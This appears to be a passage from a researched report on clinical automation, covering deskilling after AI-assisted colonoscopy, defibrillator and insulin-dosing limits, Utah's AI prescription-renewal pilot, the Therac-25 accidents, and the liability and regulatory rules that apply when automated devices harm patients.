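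*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports a further objection, that neither the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced adenomas showed a statistically significant fall, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But adenomas per colonoscopy did fall by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportion as the drop in the detection rate, and the study may have been too small to confirm it. The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, which endoscopists found about as often as before, though that result is also compatible with a fall of nearly half.

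Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that endoscopists who grow used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, they could still do the task well but were trying less hard, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The study did not follow them long enough to find out. In a December 2025 reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described it as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

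### Studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested how endoscopists perform after AI is removed. The trial followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The main outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

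| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100–1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's polyp detection changed significantly between the first and last phases. Six endoscopists found polyps less often at the end than at the start, five more often, and two about as often, which is roughly what chance would produce.

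Among the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before it, but the result is compatible with anything from 24% lower to 12% higher. A loss as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible. The trial also counted only larger polyps, so it could have missed a decline in finding small adenomas. The results for the inexperienced endoscopists are harder to interpret because they had nearly a year and a half of additional practice between the first and last phases, and the resulting improvement could have hidden a loss.

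The Norwegian and Polish results can both be right. In Poland the endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas in Norway the researchers had taken it away. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once people stop using AI. That would be good news for a hospital that abandons its software, but most hospitals will keep theirs. Their clinicians will have to work without it mainly during unexpected failures, which is closer to the situation in Poland.

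Endoscopists at a Japanese hospital also alternated between working with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed the hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. They analysed 4,712 patients, matched so that the groups with and without AI were similar. Endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas maintained a higher detection rate without AI, and the others showed no significant change.

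Three years is long enough for a lasting loss of skill to appear, but people could also improve in that time for other reasons. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the result reassuring but notes that it comes from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the software.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, notes that endoscopists found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI than with it. The rate for invasive cancer was more than twice as high without AI. The letter suggests that AI may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. Unmeasured differences between the patients could also explain the gap, even though the groups were well matched on measured characteristics. If AI is distracting endoscopists, an endoscopist's adenoma detection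 rate could hold steady while she became worse at finding large adenomas and invasive cancers.

### Trainees and people learning new tasks

Randomized trials of AI for trainees, such as those pooled in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, compare colonoscopies with AI to colonoscopies without it, so they cannot show whether a trainee who learned with AI would later manage without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked at later performance and found that people who had trained with AI performed better colonoscopies. But the study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists, so a couple of talented trainees could have produced the difference.

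Better-controlled evidence on learning comes from outside medicine. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a randomized experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which secondary-school students practised mathematics with or without AI. Those with unrestricted AI did better during practice but worse than the others once they worked alone. In another experiment by Shen and Tamkin, programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library.

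*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found something similar with fraction problems. Participants with AI solved more of the first 12 problems than the control group, but solved fewer and skipped more after the researchers removed the AI. The skipping suggests that people were less willing to make the effort, which is consistent with the suspicion about the Polish endoscopists.

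People do not always lose skill after using automation. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had help from AI in a game played with discs later played no worse without it, on average, than people who had never had it. Those who often explained their reasoning aloud while using the AI did better, though they may have been better players to begin with. The AI users also rated their own unaided play more highly than the control group rated theirs, although they had not reliably played better. If clinicians misjudge themselves in the same way, a hospital cannot rely on them to report that they are out of practice.

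These experiments mostly involved people learning or practising a task over a short period. They are better evidence on never-skilling, where people fail to acquire a skill in the first place, than on whether an anaesthetist with 20 years' experience will forget how to adjust a drug dose.

Some AI is designed to let people do a task they never learned. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (Bennett, Wild and colleagues, 2026), a position statement from the British Society of Echocardiography, discusses software that guides a person with little training through an ultrasound scan of the heart. This could bring scans to places without specialists. But the operator may not recognise a poor image or an important abnormality, and the software may hide the problem by producing a scan that looks adequate.

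### Ventilators, anaesthesia and rehabilitation robots

All the clinical studies of lost skill described here concern colonoscopy. None measured whether anaesthetists become worse at adjusting propofol by hand after years of closed-loop control, whether intensive-care staff forget how to set a ventilator, or whether therapists who work with robots lose their feel for a patient's movement.

There is some reason to expect clinicians to lose skill, because closed-loop controllers take away more practice than detection software does. An endoscopist using detection software still handles the camera and inspects every part of the bowel herself. In the study of severe lung injury described earlier, clinicians using the automatic ventilator had to make only about an eighth of the usual manual adjustments. Aviation may be a closer parallel than colonoscopy. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk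 and Mori cite research in which heavy use of automation weakened pilots' manual flying skills.

Intensive-care staff still treat patients for whom automatic ventilation is unsuitable, and therapists still treat many patients without a robot. This practice may be enough to preserve their skills. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by asking staff from units with and without automatic ventilation to manage the same simulated patients by hand.

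### Practice without AI and simulated failures

The most common proposal is regular practice with the AI switched off. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduling this practice, in routine work or in simulation, and auditing clinicians' performance separately with and without AI. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, want trainees to form their own assessment before seeing the AI's recommendation, then explain what it added and where it might be wrong. They also propose simulations in which the trainee has to recognise that the AI's advice conflicts with the patient's condition. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests restricting trainees' access to AI until they have basic competence, and monitoring clinicians' skills over the long term.

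Neither Van de Sande and colleagues nor Vaishya and Vaish tested their proposals. The colonoscopy studies test the first one indirectly, with conflicting results. The Polish endoscopists performed 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived, which is far more practice than most hospitals would schedule, and their unaided detection still fell. If AI caused the fall, switching it off on some days did not prevent it. The Japanese endoscopists had a similar mix of colonoscopies with and without AI and did not decline. Perhaps practice works only if someone also measures the results and gives feedback, but neither study tested this.

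Practising without AI may also harm patients. If AI raises detection by 8 percentage points, then for every 100 colonoscopies done without it for practice, about eight more patients with adenomas will have none of them detected. Recorded examinations or simulators would avoid this. They are also the only acceptable way to practise for a controller that delivers a dangerous dose, since nobody can deliberately cause such a failure in a real patient. The simulated sepsis cases described earlier show that researchers can measure whether doctors stop a bad dose, but they don't yet show whether repeated practice makes doctors better at it.

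Another option is to change the software, which has experimental support, though not in medicine. In the mathematics experiment, a version of the AI that supported students' learning step by step avoided most of the harm that the unrestricted version caused. A controller could prompt the therapist to enter her own estimate before showing its 30%, at least in some sessions. This would keep her in practice and give the clinic a record of how her estimates change over time.

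### When losing a skill is acceptable

Van de Sande and colleagues respond to the worry about deskilling by suggesting that clinicians may be shifting their skill to other tasks. An endoscopist who no longer has to watch every frame for polyps can concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about the growths she finds. They compare this shift to using calculators and autopilots, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the machine is absent, working poorly or misleading.

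For routine detection, whether the exchange is worthwhile depends partly on how often the AI is available. Let *B* be the detection rate before AI, *U* the unaided rate afterwards and *A* the rate with AI. Overall detection improves if the share of colonoscopies with AI is greater than

(*B* − *U*) / (*A* − *U*).

Suppose the whole Polish fall in detection without AI, from 28.4% to 22.4%, was real. If AI adds 8.1 percentage points to the old rate, overall detection improves as long as AI is available for more than 43% of colonoscopies. If it adds 8.1 points to the new, lower rate, AI must be available for more than 74% of them. At the 25.3% that the Polish centres achieved with AI, detection would be worse than before even if AI were used in every colonoscopy.

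Larger studies support the more optimistic figures. In *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, Calafiore (2026) reports that detection rose with AI for endoscopists at every skill level, based on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US Veterans hospitals. But *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that many of the additional adenomas are tiny, and that no randomized trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

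The reply is less convincing for machines that control treatment. If polyp-detection software fails, the endoscopist can continue with a somewhat lower chance of finding an adenoma, or postpone the examination. A fallback setting may keep a patient stable for a while after a ventilator's automatic mode fails, but someone soon has to choose new settings. The autopilot example also fits the reply poorly because, as Vaishya and Vaish note, the US aviation regulator still tells pilots to maintain their manual flying skills.

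Not every clinician needs every skill, however. A hospital could leave its dose limits to a few specialists who regularly treat patients by hand, and let other staff lose some skill at routine adjustments. But whoever is at the bedside has to recognise when a patient is in trouble. If the controller could exceed its limits, that person might be the only protection against a faulty sensor, and the hospital would need good evidence that she could still recognise the signs.

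## Records from systems in use, and accidents

For decades, some devices have treated patients without a clinician approving each treatment. The implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD), for example, sits in the chest, monitors the heartbeat and gives an electric shock when it detects a rhythm that could kill. A physician sets the device's rules beforehand because there is no time to ask for approval when such a rhythm occurs.

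### Implantable defibrillators

*Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* explains that an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) begins treatment when the heart rate stays above a programmed rate for a programmed duration. Both thresholds work as safety limits, because raising them restricts when the device may act. If they are too low, the device may shock someone whose heart is racing from exercise. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* notes that such shocks are painful and can disturb the heart's rhythm. Setting the thresholds too high may leave a lethal rhythm untreated.

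Physicians used to set the thresholds low because they believed that only fast treatment would prevent sudden death. The MADIT-RIT trial tested this belief in 1,500 patients. One group had conventional settings, another had devices that treated only heart rates of at least 200 beats a minute, and a third had devices that waited longer before acting. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports a 79% lower hazard of inappropriate shocks and a 55% lower hazard of death than with conventional settings. The physicians' limits had been wrong, and correcting them meant restricting the device further rather than letting it override them.

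Many physicians were slow to apply this result. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* (Martini, Kalscheur and colleagues, 2022) cites a registry of patients whose devices predated the trial. Within 20 months of the trial's publication, physicians had reprogrammed 64% of these devices, but only 2% had the settings that the trial supported. The choice depended heavily on the individual physician. Some may have seen no reason to change a device that had not yet given an inappropriate shock.

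This is stronger evidence against clinicians' limits than the disagreements between the Lokomat therapists, because a randomized trial had shown which settings were better. But a clinic can correct its limits without letting the device choose them. Martini and colleagues applied one set of thresholds to all 193 eligible patients at their clinic. None of them received inappropriate treatment, compared with 2.4% of 254 earlier patients, and death rates were similar. The benefit is uncertain because the groups came from different years and nearly all the patients were men, but the clinic showed that it could change the thresholds on every eligible patient's device.

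Frodi, Diederichsen and colleagues (2024), in *Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy*, followed 2,998 patients with implanted defibrillators at a Copenhagen hospital for a median of 4.3 years. Of these, 12.1% received at least one appropriate shock and 2.7% at least one inappropriate shock. Inappropriate shocks most often occurred because the device misclassified a fast rhythm in the heart's upper chambers as a more dangerous one. Both kinds of shock became rarer after experts recommended new settings in 2015.

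| Year of implantation | Patients for each one with an appropriate shock | Patients for each one with an inappropriate shock |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2015 | 8 | 36 |
| After 2015 | 15 | 86 |

Better drugs may account for part of the change. An "appropriate" shock doesn't always save a life, since some dangerous rhythms stop by themselves.

Inappropriate shocks are more common with some devices and patients. In *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year*, 7.1% of patients had one within a year of receiving a newer type of ICD with its lead outside the heart and veins. In *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children*, a 14-year study, 22% of patients had one, but the rate fell sharply after physicians raised the thresholds.

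Higher thresholds have also harmed some patients. Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020), in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, acknowledge reports of bad outcomes with the recommended settings and revise the settings to make such outcomes rarer. They still give more weight to randomized trials and large registries than to individual cases. No threshold prevents both unnecessary shocks and missed arrhythmias, so physicians have to decide how many unnecessary shocks to accept to avoid missing one arrhythmia.

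### UpDoc

UpDoc, the insulin-dosing software, also works within limits that a clinician sets. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets, the rule for adjusting the dose, and the instructions for high or low glucose. The patient reports readings by voice, text or a connected sensor, and the software uses the clinician's rule to calculate the next dose.

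The agency cleared UpDoc in December 2025 because it was substantially equivalent to an older product, d-Nav. The submission included software documentation and tests of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely, but no clinical studies. The clearance is therefore not evidence that patients do better with UpDoc.

The FDA also authorised some later changes in advance, including one to the "maximum configurable insulin dose". This appears to be the highest maximum that a clinician can enter for any patient. Raising it would not by itself change anyone's dose, but the system would then accept larger typing errors. The manufacturer must notify users of such changes and keep the dosing rule deterministic, meaning that the same data always produce the same dose. Even with a sound rule, the dose could still be wrong if a conversational interface recorded a glucose reading of 140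 as 240.

In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) tested a similar system on an Amazon smart speaker. They randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to the speaker or to usual care for eight weeks.

| | Voice system | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
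| Reached glucose control | 81% | 25% |
| Average number of dose adjustments | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Episodes of mild low glucose | 11 | 10 |

The system adjusted doses far more often, which probably explains most of the benefit. It applied a published rule that the clinician had approved, so it did not need better judgment than a clinician's. None of the 16 patients using the system had severe low glucose, but with so few patients, the true risk over eight weeks could have been as high as about one in six.

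Clinicians changed the plan once for four of those 16 patients. The changes included adjustments to the target range and the maximum dose. In this trial, the person who had set the limit could see the patient's readings online and revise the limit, so the software did not need authority to exceed it.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Since January 2026, Utah has tested software from the company Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows renewals for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software may not prescribe a new drug or change a dose. It can renew about 190 drugs, including blood-pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants and contraceptives, but no controlled substances.

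A patient first proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The software checks a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It must pass the case to a physician if:

- the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule;
- the information conflicts;
- the case is too complex, or the patient may have a complication from the drug.

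The patient can also ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist can refer any renewal back to one.

The agreement reduces physicians' involvement in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every renewal afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases. The plan may have changed, since the agreement lets the state amend it in writing, but a 10% check would be much weaker than a review of every renewal.

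Physicians were still approving each renewal in the Utah pilot as of about August 2026, although press accounts conflict on this. A status update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months after the launch, states that a licensed practitioner must authorise every request in the first phase. According to Fierce Healthcare, the pilot was still in that phase after seven months. This puts it at A2, human-confirmed execution, on Liu and Liu's scale. At the launch, Medical Economics (2026) reported that the system could approve some renewals without a physician signing off, and Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called the AI autonomous. These accounts describe what the agreement permits later.

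The state published results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The table shows the percentages reported by Fierce Healthcare as numbers per 1,000 requests.

| Software's decision | Physicians' judgement | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
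| Renew | Neither physician agreed | 22 |
| Refer to a physician | Referral was appropriate | 193 |
| Refer to a physician | Referral was overly cautious | 87 |

According to the state's headline figure, 97% of the recommended renewals were appropriate. The first physician accepted 91%. A second physician reviewed only the remaining 9%, for which the first had wanted more information. The state counted a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. A second review of some of the 655 renewals the first physician accepted might also have found problems.

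The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, which has an interest in the result. They also relied on information that the software had gathered. If the software failed to learn that a patient had fainted twice, the physician might not have known either and could have approved the renewal it recommended. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. This is a useful benchmark for routine judgements but cannot reveal an error that the reviewers and the AI all make. The state has started an independent evaluation.

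The software erred mostly on the side of caution, making about four unnecessary referrals for every renewal that neither physician accepted. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. That would reduce unnecessary referrals but might also approve some requests that needed a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state welcomed the caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

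In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. It objected that the state had told it about the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that each renewal requires a fresh assessment, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards. The state kept the pilot running and formed a working group with the board.

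The board's medical objection has some merit, because a database of dispensed drugs does not show whether a patient's kidneys are failing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that medical records matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats, but it recommends encouraging patients to share their records instead of requiring it. Its reasons are that many patients have no regular doctor, that ordinary renewals often get little review, and that people are also harmed when they run out of medicine. These are fair points about access, but they do not show that the software's renewals are as safe as a physician's.

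The memorandum also criticises the drug list, the pilot's main safety limit. Clinical experts had reviewed the list before the launch, but it still included flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, which the memorandum proposes removing. The memorandum says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but also proposes requiring laboratory results for three drugs that prevent clots and for a diuretic. The limit was therefore too wide by the state's later judgement. People discovered this by reading the list, before anyone had reported a serious injury.

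### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, shows how patients can be harmed when designers remove a safety limit that works independently of the software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses in the United States and Canada between 1985 and 1987. At least three patients died of their injuries.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. If the strong beam came on without the target, it hit the patient directly. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate hardware interlocks that blocked the beam when the settings were unsafe. The designers of the Therac-25 left these out and relied on software for the checks.

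In two accidents at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. The software did not register the correction if she made it within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The screen then showed the right treatment, but the machine was set up wrongly. In the first accident, the patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads in a small area instead of the prescribed 180.

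The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain, and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. Operators were used to frequent minor faults and could resume treatment with one key, so the operator pressed it, and the beam hit the patient again. A similar error would occur if a controller exceeded its ceiling because a sensor read too low.

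The Therac-25 had no independent limit, its software check failed, and a person dismissed the last warning without knowing what it meant. The Therac-20 is a rough comparison because its software contained the same editing fault, but the fault only blew fuses and did not overdose anyone because the hardware interlocks still worked. After the accidents, the manufacturer added independent hardware protection to the Therac-25.

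A dose ceiling on a modern controller needs similar independence. If the same program calculates the dose and enforces the ceiling, one fault can cause both to fail. This is a reason to build some limits outside the controller, where its software cannot change them.

### Two recent recalls

A maximum dose cannot protect a patient who gets too little treatment. In 2024, Tandem Diabetes Care recalled a version of the iPhone app for its automated insulin pump. The app could crash and restart repeatedly, which drained the pump's battery until the pump stopped delivering insulin. By mid-April, there had been 224 reports of injury and none of death. The maximum dose was neither wrong nor bypassed, but nothing stopped the app from draining the battery.

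In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could give falsely low readings for long periods. The company had received worldwide reports of 736 serious adverse events and seven deaths that might be related. Some automated insulin pumps take their readings from the Libre 3 Plus, and a falsely low reading can make a pump withhold insulin that the patient needs. Many people use these sensors without an automated pump, and the totals do not show how many of those harmed had one.

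A maximum dose would have been the wrong kind of limit here too. A minimum dose might help, but would be dangerous whenever the low glucose reading was correct. A safer design might limit how long the pump can withhold insulin before it prompts for a fingertip blood test.

### Missing reports, denominators and comparisons

Many injuries never reach a recall notice or a state's monthly report. A patient whose blood pressure tablet has become unsuitable may feel dizzy and not blame the prescription renewal. Utah stated in its early status update that nobody had reported a serious incident, but this does not show that none occurred. Manufacturers may also fail to pass on what they know. After the first accident in Tyler, the Therac-25's manufacturer told the hospital that it knew of no other overexposures, although patients elsewhere had already complained.

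Even a complete count of injuries would not be enough to calculate the risk to each user. For the 224 injuries in the Tandem recall, that calculation would also require knowing how many people used that version of the app and for how long. The Danish defibrillator registry is much more informative because it records every implantation and follows the patients. Frodi and colleagues used it to calculate a rate of about 0.5 first inappropriate shocks for every 100 patients a year.

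The registry still had no comparison group of similar patients without a defibrillator. Utah's pilot also lacks a comparison group, and its users chose to take part, so they may be healthier or more organised than other patients. Suppose two physicians would both reject the same 3% of the software's renewals. That would be worrying if they rejected 1% of renewals by ordinary doctors, but encouraging if they rejected 6%.

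Records also misrepresent the effects of safety limits. Stiles and colleagues point out that patients do not know when their defibrillator has spared them an unnecessary shock, whereas physicians record in detail a failure to treat a deadly rhythm. Similarly, nobody files an injury report when a maximum dose setting prevents an overdose. Some harm from limits is also hard to see, such as months of slow recovery because a therapist set the minimum level of support too high.

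Utah could fill some of these gaps because Doctronic must already report how many requests the software accepts and refuses, and any adverse outcomes it learns of. If outside physicians also reviewed a random sample of ordinary renewals, without knowing whether a doctor or the software had made each decision, the state could compare their error rates. To compare injuries, it would have to follow both groups of patients through hospital and pharmacy records, since many patients would never report a problem.

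## Who is held responsible when a patient is harmed

Suppose the patient's knee sensor slips during the invented walking session. The controller underestimates the help she needs and lowers the support from 60% to 30%, below the therapist's floor of 50%. She falls and breaks her hip. She can sue the therapist, the hospital, the manufacturer or all three, but she has to prove something different against each.

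In a 2025 survey by the World Health Organization's European office, only four countries, fewer than one in ten, had liability standards for errors by AI systems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability*. US law is also unsettled. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* (2026) predicts that US courts will apply existing law and look for a person or company to hold responsible, because software cannot pay damages or appear in court.

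### Negligence and the therapist

Negligence is carelessness that the law treats as a wrong. American states differ in the details, but the patient generally has to prove four things:

1. The therapist owed her a duty of care.
2. The therapist breached it by doing less than a reasonably careful therapist would have done.
3. The breach caused the injury.
4. The injury is one that the law compensates.

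The first and last are easy to prove here. To prove a breach, the patient would normally need other therapists to testify about good practice. The therapist's floor of 50% looks careful, so the patient would have to find fault elsewhere. Perhaps the therapist did not check the sensor, or knew from earlier sessions that the controller ignored floors and used it anyway.

Causation may be harder to prove. In a civil court, the patient must show that the carelessness more probably than not caused the injury. If the therapist was looking at her phone when the patient fell, but an attentive therapist would have prevented only 30% of such falls, the patient would usually lose this claim. Some states make exceptions for a lost chance of a better outcome.

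Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of good practice may change to include the use of AI. If most clinics let a controller set the support, a therapist who switched it off might one day have to justify that decision.

### The hospital and the manufacturer

A hospital usually has to pay for its employees' negligence at work even if it did nothing wrong itself. It can also be negligent in its own right, for example if it failed to train staff, or if it didn't check whether a mode that lets the controller exceed limits was safe before switching it on.

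The claim against the manufacturer falls under product liability, which concerns the product more than anyone's conduct. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect means that a particular robot differs from its design, for instance because it has a badly made sensor clip. A design defect affects every robot of that model. The third kind is a missing or inadequate warning.

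In many states, a patient who alleges a design defect has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The clamp described at the start is an obvious candidate because it is cheap and other devices already have one. The manufacturer could reply that a clamp would have deprived other patients of useful practice. In the invented example of 1,000 sessions, going below the floor helped the patient in 20 sessions and hurt the patient in 10. The strength of the reply would depend on how much the 20 patients gained and how badly the 10 were hurt, which no trial of rehabilitation robots has measured.

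The manufacturer of a device for professional use generally has to warn the clinician, not the patient. If the manual explains that the controller can go below the floor, the patient has a weaker claim against the manufacturer for failure to warn and a stronger claim against the therapist, who had been warned of the danger.

Some patients cannot bring these claims. The US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the FDA's premarket approval, its strictest review, blocks most state-law claims about a device's design and warnings. Implanted defibrillators go through that review. Devices such as UpDoc, which the FDA cleared as equivalent to an older product, generally lack this protection. A patient may therefore have fewer legal options against the maker of a high-risk implant than against the maker of a simpler device.

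Contracts can also affect who is liable. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful-death case about software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. That argument suits software that gives advice, but it would be much less convincing from the maker of a controller that had overridden a therapist's decision.

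Other companies use similar wording. The terms of service for the software in the Utah pilot disclaim liability, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides from a malpractice-insurance provider, advises buyers to negotiate such disclaimers away, ask for indemnification (a promise by the developer to cover their losses), and make sure the developer has enough insurance to keep that promise.

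### If the therapist approved, could have intervened or had no control

The therapist's control over the change to 30% affects all three claims. No court has decided this case, so the table gives only the likely direction of each effect.

| | Claim against the therapist | Claim against the hospital | Claim against the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She approved 30% | Strongest, if a careful therapist would have refused | Pays for her negligence, and for its own if it gave her no time to check | Weaker, unless the screen misled her |
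| She could have stopped it | Depends on how much warning and time she had | Depends on training, staffing and alarms | Fairly strong, because the design relied on a quick human reaction |
| She could not stop it | Weak, unless she knew this when she chose the device | Strong if it knowingly enabled this mode | Strongest |

A therapist who approved the change made the decision herself, but her mistake is not automatically negligence. Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, so her lawyer could argue that an ordinarily careful therapist would have made the same mistake. A court could still find that careful therapists check the sensor before they approve support below their own minimum.

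If she had only a stop button, the court would need to know how quickly she could have used it. Suppose the controller works like the LOPES II algorithm, which changes the level by at most 10 points every three steps. The level would first pass the floor when it dropped from 50% to 40%, and reach 30% three steps later. She would have a few seconds to notice the change, decide it was wrong and press the button, so the button would be weak evidence that she had control.

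Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, offers another way to analyse the case. According to Mondaq's article, an agent's authority can come from explicit instructions, which for software may include settings and permissions. On that view, the controller had no authority to go below the 50% floor. But authority can also be implied if a user repeatedly lets the software do something without stepping in. If the therapist had watched the controller go below her floor for weeks and said nothing, the manufacturer could argue that she had accepted it. Therapists who see a machine cross a limit therefore have a legal reason to object promptly and in writing, even if no one is hurt.

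### The FDA's test for exempt decision support

To qualify for the exemption from American device regulation described at the start, decision-support software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a professional's decisions or gives her recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
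4. It lets her independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The walking controller is not exempt, because it reads sensors and acts on the patient. A version that only displayed 30% would probably not be exempt either. CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulatory matters, says that signals and patterns make software more likely to count as a device. Software that suggested a level of support based on the therapist's notes might be exempt.

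For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patients it is for and the data it needs. Frier Levitt, a law firm, says the agency also wants a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. These disclosures make a review possible, but they are not evidence that a busy clinician carries one out.

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance but kept the four criteria, which Congress wrote. The older guidance treated software for time-critical decisions as a device. According to the National Law Review, the new version removes most of that language but keeps it in at least one place, possibly by mistake. The FDA now considers time pressure and the level of automation when it judges whether a clinician can independently review the advice. It will also generally no longer enforce its device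 rules for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

The revision gives developers more freedom, but a tool that leaves a doctor ten seconds to accept a dose could still fail the fourth criterion. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* notes that the guidance describes the FDA's current thinking and is not legally enforceable. A court could therefore read the statute differently.

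Exempt software can perform badly without the FDA having examined it. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an independent study. Hospitals used the model as decision support without FDA clearance. The exemption may also expose clinicians to more blame, because it assumes that they do not rely primarily on the software. A developer can use that assumption in court much as the Alabama developer used its licence.

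### European rules on oversight and defective products

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties before any patient is harmed. AI in a medical device is generally high-risk under the Act if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

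A controller that gave the therapist no way to intervene would plainly conflict with Article 14. The case is less clear for a controller that went below the minimum she set but had a working stop button. Article 14 protects her power to intervene but does not require a machine to obey limits set in advance. It does require oversight that matches the system's risk and autonomy, so a regulator could reasonably conclude that a stop button is not enough when a patient can fall within three steps.

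Article 26 covers organisations, such as hospitals, that use high-risk systems. According to Cognizant, they must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A hospital that tells a therapist to supervise a robot but forbids her to switch it off has not given her the necessary authority. The logs would help an injured patient show what the controller did.

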